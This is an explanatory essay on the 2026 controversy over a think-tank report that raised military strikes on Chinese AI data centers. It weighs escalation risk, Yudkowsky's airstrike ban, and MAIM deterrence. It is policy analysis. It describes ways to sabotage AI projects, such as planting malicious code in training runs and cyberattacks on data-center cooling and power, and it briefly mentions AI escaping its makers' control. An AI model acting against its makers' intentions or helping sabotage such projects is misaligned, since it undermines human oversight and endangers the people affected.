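# Military strikes on AI data centers: the objection that they would start a war, and whether AI competition is a military threat

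## The 2026 dispute over striking Chinese data centers

AI data centers house the computers that states and companies use to build or operate advanced artificial intelligence. Strategists had raised the possibility of military strikes on them for several years before a report brought it to a wider public in September 2026. Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and foreign policy think tank, wrote the report, which examined how the United States and China might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. He recommended, among other things, that the US government rehearse when and how it might step in to stop China from developing AGI. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he wanted officials to consider measures including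 strikes on Chinese data centers. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by the newspaper, replied that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, dismissed the idea as a dangerous delusion.

The dispute mixes two questions that people can answer separately: whether a strike would start a war, and whether a rival's progress in a general-purpose technology ever gives a state reason to use force.

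### What an AI data center is, and why it makes a target

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. The ones at issue here hold many thousands of specialized chips. Developers use them to train an AI model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. They then use them to run the model, so that it answers requests or carries out tasks. The current path to more capable AI depends on gathering such chips in very large data centers (CNAS 2025).

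During training the chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them close together. A large site can draw as much electricity as a city, needs heavy cooling equipment, and takes construction crews many months to build. All of this is hard to hide from a satellite. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI program would therefore have physical targets to strike, which it would not have if it wanted to stop the rival's progress in pure mathematics.

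Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. The military writers Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the new giant campuses to become high-value targets. Iran had already attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

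### Some terms

A kinetic strike destroys things physically, with missiles, bombs or drones, while a cyberattack works through software and networks and may leave the building standing.

Strategists and lawyers distinguish pre-emptive from preventive strikes, though everyday English often treats the words as synonyms. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striker believes is imminent, as when a state sees its neighbor arming bombers and hits them on the runway. A preventive strike targets a threat that may not arise for years, if at all. Bombing a Chinese data center to keep China from finishing an AGI system would be preventive, unless the United States also believed that China was about to attack.

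A casus belli is an act or situation that a state treats as justifying war. Supporters of a strike have to argue that an unfinished AI system gives Washington a casus belli, while bombing a data center would give Beijing a far more conventional one. Escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence, scope or aims, can happen without anyone intending it.

### What Stokes recommends

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) appeared on 27 August. Stokes is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and earlier served in the White House on then Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to his CNAS biography page, *Jacob Stokes*. Others had considered attacking data centers before him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that states should be ready to bomb a rogue data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence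 Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Stokes makes no forecast about whether or when AGI will arrive. He stipulates a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and then reasons about how the two governments would behave there, a method he describes as informed speculation. He proposes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

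- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI systems act against their makers' intentions;
- political effects that follow from the rest.

For each he also looks for limits, because he thinks the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

Much of his summary is more measured than its reputation suggests. He finds China's intentions mixed. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. He also doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance. The winner would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, at a cost that made sense compared with the alternatives, and might fail. If the prize is uncertain and China may not be racing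 very hard, the case for a bombing campaign that carries a large risk of war is weaker.

Stokes examines choices in four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. A preventive strike would come in one of the first two phases, and an attack on a finished system in the third. Stokes adds that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. A government considering a preventive strike could not then tell whether it was acting years early or too late.

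He ends with nine recommendations to US policymakers, here in paraphrase:

1. Balance near-term and long-term bets on AI.
2. Keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI development.
3. Set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and put AGI on the agenda.
4. Build a technically competent way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems.
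5. Run a scenario exercise on the conditions under which the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort, and by what means.
6. Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.
7. Limit and counter the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure.
8. Offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without needless constraints on their own choices.
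9. Cushion AGI's effects on society at home and abroad.

The scenario exercise caused the dispute. In such an exercise, officials and experts play through an imagined crisis to learn which decisions they would face and what they would wish they had known. Taking part does not commit anyone to act. "Intervene" is also a broad verb, and CNAS's summary of the recommendation does not mention force.

According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes asks the government to study the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures. He worries about a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China, which he thinks is possible given the country's advances in robotics and other AI with a physical body. Such a breakthrough could erase the American lead, which the research group Epoch AI measures in months. If it happened, the newspaper reported, he wants Washington to consider extreme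 actions, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, and preventive strikes before China has AGI. Agencies would need to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

He defends theft more openly than the other options. He argues that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify it "legally and normatively", though he notes that US intelligence has for decades not been organized to collect technological secrets.

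Stokes returned to the subject at an online event on 3 September. The newspaper did not name the event, but the only one that CNAS advertised for that day, in its *Sharper* (2026), was a debate on AI models that anyone can download. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this task to the way an earlier generation of policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked backwards to its consequences for policy. He said the best case for the talks on AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were to hold in Washington later that month was that both sides would find them constructive.

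Stokes's remark about intelligence arguably goes a step beyond the written recommendation for an exercise to explore what officials might do. Deciding what evidence would justify a strike, and then presumably collecting it, starts to make a strike possible. That is still a long way from recommending one, but defending Stokes by saying he only asked for an exercise leaves out this remark.

### What the press made of it

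The South China Morning Post kept the verb "consider" in its headline, which the blogger ludditus copied in *Quick Luddite Notes* under the comment "Look who wants to start another war!" Wilkins (2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, also kept the verb in its headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A week later, other headlines dropped it. TechRadar's was phrased as an instruction, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and the German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centers". WinFuture's writer also replaced AGI in his opening lines with superintelligence, a much stronger notion. Hendrycks and colleagues use that word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In Bulgaria, the headline of Dir.bg's *Съветник на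 Обама* called Stokes an adviser to Obama who wants the bombing if America loses the race, although the article correctly associates him with Biden.

Smaller changes inside the articles matter more. Wilkins quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He takes the laggard to be the United States, though the general wording would equally fit either the US or China if it fell behind. TechRadar then reports Stokes as saying that the US "should" do this, which turns a description of a possible move into advice. Wilkins, TechRadar and Dir.bg all say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he assumes its arrival for the sake of argument and declines to judge whether it will come. The South China Morning Post wrote of preventive strikes, but the Global Times printed "preemptive strike" in quotation marks,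 which would mean that Stokes was imagining a response to an imminent Chinese attack.

Most of the coverage's impact came from two quotations. In one, Stokes describes a final option, kinetic attacks, as "destroying things with missiles and bombs". In the other, he says data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Journalists probably did not make these up, although neither is on the CNAS web page for the report, which contains only the executive summary and introduction. The South China Morning Post's article includes neither quotation, but its reporter also found kinetic measures and strikes on data centers in the report, so the evidence that the report discusses them does not depend on Futurism.

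The exact wording is less certain than the number of outlets reporting it might suggest, because all the reports may well go back to one journalist's reading. *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, published by Azernews in Azerbaijan, credits Futurism for the sentence about munitions. TechRadar credits the South China Morning Post, but the sentence about missiles and bombs does not appear there. Dir.bg's account covers the same points as Futurism's.

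If the quotations are genuine, they also read differently in context. Stokes introduces the missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option, with the most escalation risk. He also writes, in a sentence Dir.bg gives in translation, that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. TechRadar's writer quotes the warning about escalation and presents it as a suggestion "of a rapid escalation in response".

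Chinese coverage was angrier, but more exact about the report's status. The headline of 观察者网 (Guancha)'s *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) calls the proposal reckless in the extreme, but the article concedes that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) also carries this text. By then, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also had a machine-written entry on the report. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* classes the report as a hazard and describes the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless".

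"Widely" somewhat overstates the range of critics. The word "reckless" came from Hartung, and the Chinese articles took it from him through the South China Morning Post. The Global Times cites analysts inside the US who warn of a shooting war, but that phrasing is also Hartung's. The other objections in the coverage are mostly the journalists' own. For instance, TechRadar's writer asks whether the same logic would entitle China to bomb American data centers, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

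### Hartung's objection

William Hartung works at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog in Washington, and has written for decades about military spending and the arms trade. He is the only arms specialist whom the coverage quotes against Stokes. People were already discussing AGI as a security problem before the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a forum the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The participants discussed how policymakers should understand advanced AI, and what might signal a shift toward more general and autonomous systems. Some caution about military options had come from CNAS itself. The think tank lists among its own work a 2025 commentary for The Dispatch that includes military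 preemption among the policies people had floated for AGI. The commentary's advice is to start from humility, since no one knows whether AGI is possible.

Hartung told the South China Morning Post that strikes on Chinese data centers would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers", with tragic consequences for everyone concerned. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack them over possible uses that may never come about. His comment contains three claims, which need different kinds of support.

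Hartung says that a strike risks a shooting war, not that it would certainly cause one. Stokes does not dispute this. He ranks kinetic attack as the option most likely to escalate and wants planners to weigh the chance of general war. At least in the words the press has quoted, neither man estimates how large the risk is or explains how destroying one building would lead to war. Dir.bg criticizes Stokes for not considering how China would probably respond. If that is right, Stokes has named the central problem and left it for the exercise to work out. That is defensible in a proposal for an exercise, but it would not be in an argument for a strike.

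Both states have nuclear weapons, which mainly affects how bad the worst outcome would be. The effect on the odds of that outcome is much less clear, because fear of nuclear war might make both governments hold back after a strike, or might make each quicker to suspect the other of preparing something worse. A government might accept a one-in-twenty chance of war with a weak opponent for a large gain, but refuse the same odds if the war could destroy its own cities.

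Hartung's remaining claim is that possible future use does not justify an attack, a claim that would hold even if the target country could not retaliate. The same computers can be used for drug research, translation or designing cyberweapons, so whoever bombs them in advance is guessing what the owner will build and how the owner will use it. Advocates of threatening data centers answer that with a sufficiently powerful technology, proof may come too late to be useful. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence of a future danger a state needs before it may use force, and whether anyone could obtain that evidence about AGI. Hartung's claim applies to preventive strikes, and much less to an attack on a system that its owner is already using to do harm.

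Hartung's three claims are all about carrying out strikes, so a person could accept them and still want officials to hold an exercise to find out how badly the options turn out. The objection to even an exercise comes from the Chinese article in 华侨网, whose author argues that openly discussing strikes on another country's data centers poisons the atmosphere, whatever Washington later decides.

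## The argument for threatening data centers, and its weak points

Worried that proof of danger may come too late, advocates of force have made two quite different proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, so he wants a worldwide ban backed by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear that one state would use superintelligence to dominate the others. They propose MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

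### A worldwide ban backed by airstrikes

Yudkowsky published his proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first idea of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first try, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, and nobody could learn from the mistake.

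He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track sales of AI chips, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, starts from his airstrike proposal.

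In Stokes's scenario, the United States would presumably strike Chinese data centers while its own kept running, whereas under Yudkowsky's plan the big American clusters would already have closed. Yudkowsky wrote that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and he didn't want anyone to present the ban as a contest between nations.

Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied on Twitter that he was not, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. The agreement's members would attack with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk would come from the target's possible retaliation. He did mean the policy to cover nuclear-armed states, including one that threatened to retaliate. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China all believed a Russian cluster might kill their populations, they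 should say well in advance that they would bomb it, so that Russia did not gamble on their backing down. He conceded that attacking a country over an agreement it had never signed would be extraordinary, and he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

How reasonable this sounds depends largely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike carries a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war that kills a third of humanity. The expected loss is about 3 percent of all lives. If the strike were certain to remove the danger, it would save lives on balance as long as the AI project had more than about a 3 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain that it would kill everyone, but someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should reject the same strike. If the strike removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would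 rise to about 33 percent. It would fall again if one counted the future generations that extinction would prevent. So even people who share Yudkowsky's fears need to know whether bombing a data center would reduce the danger.

### Deterrence between rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only that governments fear being at another state's mercy. Nobody has to believe that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might design new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. (Whether AGI would bring dominance is a separate dispute.) Promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Moscow or Beijing. The weaker states would therefore rather wreck the project than let it finish, and since everyone can foresee this, nobody could safely bid for dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level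 Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the case, predicts that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by if the United States were close to a monopoly on power.

The authors describe a ladder of measures that a worried state could climb:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the model, its training data or the production of chips.
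3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or on a nearby power plant.
4. Kinetic attacks on the data centers.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think states would probably not need to go as far as kinetic attacks. Escalating slowly gives the target several chances to back down. MIRI points out that it also suits an attacker who does not know which measures will work and has to try the milder ones first.

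MAIM also includes measures to keep the threats from escalating. States would tell each other what would provoke sabotage and how severe it would be, and they would build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would learn to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service, partly through inspections. They would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals took the protection as a sign of hostile plans.

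The last of these is a strange thing to ask of a government, since it means leaving some of the country's most valuable property open to attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a government that wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. With weaker security, rivals could see what it was doing and could stop it with hackers instead of missiles. But criminals can also exploit weak security, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals too.

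### The premises

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three premises. He casts the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker, which reverses the roles in Stokes's scenario, though the logic works for any two rivals:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI projects.
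3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The United States will not develop superintelligence alone if three conditions hold. China has to see the project coming, it has to be able to stop the project or at least slow it down a lot, and Washington has to believe that China would carry out its threats.

Delaney gives the premises probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which gives the whole argument about a 25 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one analyst's judgments, and he notes that the premises affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. He also counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If Washington held back because of the threat alone, deterrence would have worked, but the second premise would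 be false. His 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that China attacks, does real damage and gets its way than to the chance that threats alone suffice.

Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks researchers need a long pause to make AI safe might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks a nuclear war would be worse than the AI race should want to avoid the confrontation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for conflating the prediction with the recommendation.

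### Can a rival see the project coming?

Satellites can show how large a data center is and how much cooling equipment it has. Its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are working inside, and trade records show how many the owner has bought, apart from any smuggled ones. An outsider can't learn from any of this what the chips are computing. A site used to train a superintelligence can look much like one used to answer questions for millions of customers. To tell them apart, a government would need spies or hackers inside the project, or the owner's permission to inspect it.

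Even a complete count of a rival's chips can misrepresent its progress, because developers also advance by finding better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, and officials who had served under Biden and under Trump said it had surprised them. R1 is good evidence that a company can make important progress without building a conspicuous new campus, but weaker evidence that a state could hide a decisive lead this way, since it only narrowed DeepSeek's gap with the American leaders.

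Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet Union's secret first bomb test. Some senior people in Washington still refused to believe the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. Superintelligence would probably leave no such traces, and people might recognize it only gradually, after arguing about whether a given system qualified.

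One mistake a government in this position could make is to bomb a harmless site. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 large data centers house a dangerous project, and analysts correctly flag 90 percent of the dangerous sites but wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would flag 4 or 5 dangerous sites and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about two out of three flagged sites would be harmless.

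A state relying on this threat might also act too late. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put their main red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a rival can say that the line has been crossed. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a model much more capable after its main training, by training it further or by giving it software that lets it work on long tasks, so the decisive step might not show up as a new training run.

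The fear of acting too late pushes governments to strike early. AI Frontiers describes how this fear could reinforce itself, because each side suspects that the other will attack once it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so has a reason to attack first. Better spying would help, but a US spy who can find out how advanced a Chinese laboratory is can probably also steal its methods, and Beijing might respond the same way to either. Both governments would also have reason to spread false information that made their programs look less advanced than they are.

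MIRI argues that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state's threat to punish a breach only works if the state can detect the breach, and it wants the inspections to do that. To get around this problem, a state might have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than self-defense.

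The defenders answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, enough time to notice and disrupt it. They also expect security agencies to grasp the stakes, since spying on a rival's technology is already their job. Delaney is less sure about Beijing, where he thinks more people with influence doubt that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair point about blame, but a government that plans to use force based on its intelligence about a rival still needs that intelligence to be accurate.

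Yudkowsky's ban avoids much of this problem because it prohibits large clusters of chips regardless of their use, and outsiders can look for clusters. MIRI favors a similar change to MAIM, with red lines at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. But these lines would also stop much harmless and useful computing. A state enforcing them would have to bomb a site years before anyone could show that it was dangerous, which Hartung calls reckless.

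### Can a strike stop it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects would be easy to sabotage. The leading ones depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough, in their view, for a powerful state to block them for months or years. These points make a good case that an attacker could do a lot of damage, but it is harder to tell how long the damage would last.

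#### Copies and hiding places

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Once a developer has a copy in a safe place, a missile can destroy the computers that run the model without destroying the model. The developer could run fewer copies until it found other chips, which could matter a great deal if its advantage came from running millions at once. But nobody could be sure that the strike had eliminated the model.

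Destroying a data center during training does more because it interrupts the work, but developers save their progress as they go and can restart from the last good version. MIRI makes the same point about hackers who corrupt a training run, since developers watch a model's performance closely and would probably notice. It also thinks malware meant to wreck the chips would reach only some of them before operators cut the power. MIRI says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have.

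Developers could also bury their data centers or spread their training over many sites, some of which an attacker might miss. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a giant data center would take several times as long as building an ordinary one, use up money meant for chips, and make the chips very hard to replace when better ones came out. A rival could also attack during construction. These objections are strong for now, but they would weaken if developers learned to train well across distant sites, or if a government became frightened enough to pay whatever concealment cost.

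Planting malicious code in a training run might have effects that outlast the repairs. If China did this to an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, Washington might not dare to use the model for military purposes. Delaney mentions this possibility, and it fits MAIM well, because a military that cannot trust its own AI gets little advantage from having it first.

#### How much time a strike might buy

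Suppose that a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year, and that a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of them. This sounds like a crippling blow. But a country that doubles its stock each year adds as many chips in the next twelve months as it had in total before the attack. If the original stock was S, then t years later it would have had S × 2^t chips without the attack, and it has S × (2^t − 0.9) with it. The delay shrinks as the goal gets more ambitious:

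| Chips needed, compared with the stock before the attack | Reached without the attack | Reached after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | at once | after 11 months | 11 months |
| Twice as many | after 12 months | after 18 months | about 6 months |
| Four times as many | after 24 months | after 27 or 28 months | 3 to 4 months |

Twice the original stock would meet Delaney's six-month threshold, but four times the stock would not. The calculation assumes that new chips arrive on schedule and that there are data centers ready to house them. Builders would need many months to replace the halls, cooling and power supply, which would lengthen the delay, and an attacker who bombed the new sites could lengthen it much further. On the other hand, the attack could help create the crash program it was meant to prevent, because the country could pool its remaining chips. Suppose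 its leading developer had been using a fifth of the national stock, and the attack destroyed half of all the chips. If the government gave that developer the rest, it would have two and a half times as many chips as before.

Bombing chip factories could delay a rival longer than bombing data centers, because it would reduce the supply of new chips. It works best early, while the rival still lacks most of the chips it needs, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous. The main factories supplying American projects are in Taiwan, so a state trying to stop one of those projects would have to attack or blockade a third party.

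Rebuilding also gets easier with time. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply, because hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. If the United States bombed a Chinese project and carried on with its own, China could try again later, with an easier problem and an American example to learn from.

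War games offer a little evidence of how this might play out. MIRI's essay refers to two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The author had not yet seen even unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or missile strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is small, and players can only discover what a game's designers allow. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

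The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Several months might be enough for two frightened governments to start negotiating, which is roughly the hope behind MAIM. That would be of little use to Yudkowsky's plan, since he thinks the research could need some thirty years. The airstrikes he proposes make sense only to enforce a ban that most powerful states already obey. A country that struck alone while everyone else kept building would gain a few months and then have to decide whether to strike again.

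### How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organization RAND, criticized the comparison in the same month that MAIM was proposed. Wildeford and Delaney built partly on that commentary when they listed seven features that make MAD work and looked for each of them in MAIM. The table sets their findings beside Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to them and to other critics.

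| What makes MAD work | The problem for MAIM | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. | A state can approach superintelligence in many small steps. | Fully automated AI research is a usable line. Vague lines can deter too, and talks can sharpen them. |
| Defenders can see missiles coming in time to respond. | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge a visible one. | Projects are large and easy to spy on today. Inspections could help later. |
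| The victim knows who attacked. | AI could make it hard to trace an attack. | Sabotage deters even if nobody knows who did it. |
| The victim's nuclear forces survive the first strike. | Nobody knows whether the means of hitting back would survive an AI-enabled attack. | MAIM does not rely on retaliation. |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds. | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move their data centers. | Even failed threats force a rival to spend time and money on protection. |
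| Warheads do not launch themselves. | Advanced AI might escape its makers' control. | That gives other states one more reason to intervene. |
| Both sides understand the situation. | Few governments think in MAIM's terms yet. | Norms change. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics cannot refute MAIM just by showing that it differs from MAD. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. A state that sabotages a project in time does not need a surviving arsenal or a known culprit. But they overlook that without such an arsenal, leaders have less reason to wait during an alarm. A president who gets a false warning of a nuclear attack can wait, because submarines will still be able to retaliate tomorrow. Under MAIM, a leader who waits may lose the only chance to act.

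The RAND commentary makes a more damaging point: a state has little reason to give in to a MAIM threat, because giving in means losing its AI program, which is also what it would lose if it ignored the threat and was attacked.

Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C the other losses from defying the threat, such as wasted money, destroyed buildings and the risk of war. A state that halts alone gets nothing, while one that carries on can expect (1 − s) × V − C. The threat therefore deters it only if C is greater than (1 − s) × V. Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, C has to exceed a tenth of V, and V is enormous if the government believes that the winner will dominate the world. Advocates who convince governments that the prize is this large therefore make them harder to deter.

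The first of two ways to repair this is to raise C by threatening things outside the AI program. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which threatens only to make the attempt fail. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment because sabotage can only delay a project, and it warns that punishment is the less stable and more dangerous kind of deterrence.

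The other answer is to make halting more attractive. If both states stop, each gains some safety from the other's superintelligence, so giving in no longer means losing everything. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American data centers would probably also agree to limit its own program. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see deterrence as a route to agreements that states can verify and enforce. This is the best answer to the RAND objection, but it makes the threat a way to get the rival to negotiate. An attacker who wants the rival to stop while continuing its own program cannot use it. In Stokes's scenario, as the South China Morning Post describes it, Washington acts to keep China from getting AGI. The United States would then be that kind of attacker unless it was prepared to stop as well.

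The remaining question is whether anyone would believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which ought to make China think hard before it sabotages an American data center, let alone bombs one. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar fact to argue the opposite. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, nobody knows exactly where the line is, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. They conclude that vague threats can deter. That may be true, but the threat of nuclear retaliation would also help deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats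 of preventive war.

Critics and defenders also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Critics at RAND call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They add that much of the criticism blames MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. If frightened states are going to attack each other's projects anyway, agreed warnings and remotely located data centers are better than improvising in a panic.

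The argument depends heavily on that "if." Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently treat training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as unthinkable. If that restraint would last without MAIM, telling every defense ministry to prepare sabotage plans could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

The doubts apply less to spying and hacking than to missile strikes. States already spy on and hack each other without going to war, so quietly disrupting a rival's project for a few months might be worth the risk. A government would turn to missiles mainly after hacking had failed, probably because the rival had hidden or hardened its project. By then the rival would have shown that it was willing to sacrifice a great deal to continue, and the attacker would know less about where to aim.

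## How a strike on a data center could lead to war

For the nuclear war that Hartung warns of to happen, a strike would have to start a war and that war would have to turn nuclear, and neither step is automatic. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. The danger depends on what Beijing thought was happening, how it responded, and whether both governments could stop before the fighting reached their nuclear forces.

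### What Beijing would see

A data center is large, fixed and unarmored, so a weapon that reaches it will probably wreck it, but reaching it is harder. Several of China's national computing hubs are far inland, in regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, and a bomber would have to cross hundreds of kilometers of defended airspace to get to them. Planners who wanted the crew to return might first attack radars and anti-aircraft missile batteries along the route, as well as the airfields and command posts used by Chinese fighters. Using a few stealthy aircraft or long-range missiles could make some of these supporting strikes unnecessary. But the attacker would need more of them if it wanted to hit more data centers or be surer of hitting them.

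Chinese officers would therefore see radars going dark, some command posts no longer answering, and aircraft or missiles heading inland, rather than an attack on a computer building. A major war would begin in roughly the same way. The location of China's nuclear silos adds to the confusion, because many are also inland. In 2021 analysts found large new fields of silos for nuclear missiles in satellite pictures, including one in Gansu and one in Inner Mongolia. Some American bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and a radar operator can't tell which are on board.

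Beijing could not rely on a call from Washington saying that it was attacking only a few buildings, because a government planning a much bigger attack would say the same thing to keep Chinese forces from dispersing for a few more hours. Beijing would have to judge by what American forces were doing. A careful attacker would make matters worse by putting its ships and bases in the western Pacific on alert in case China hit back, since this would look a lot like preparing a second wave.

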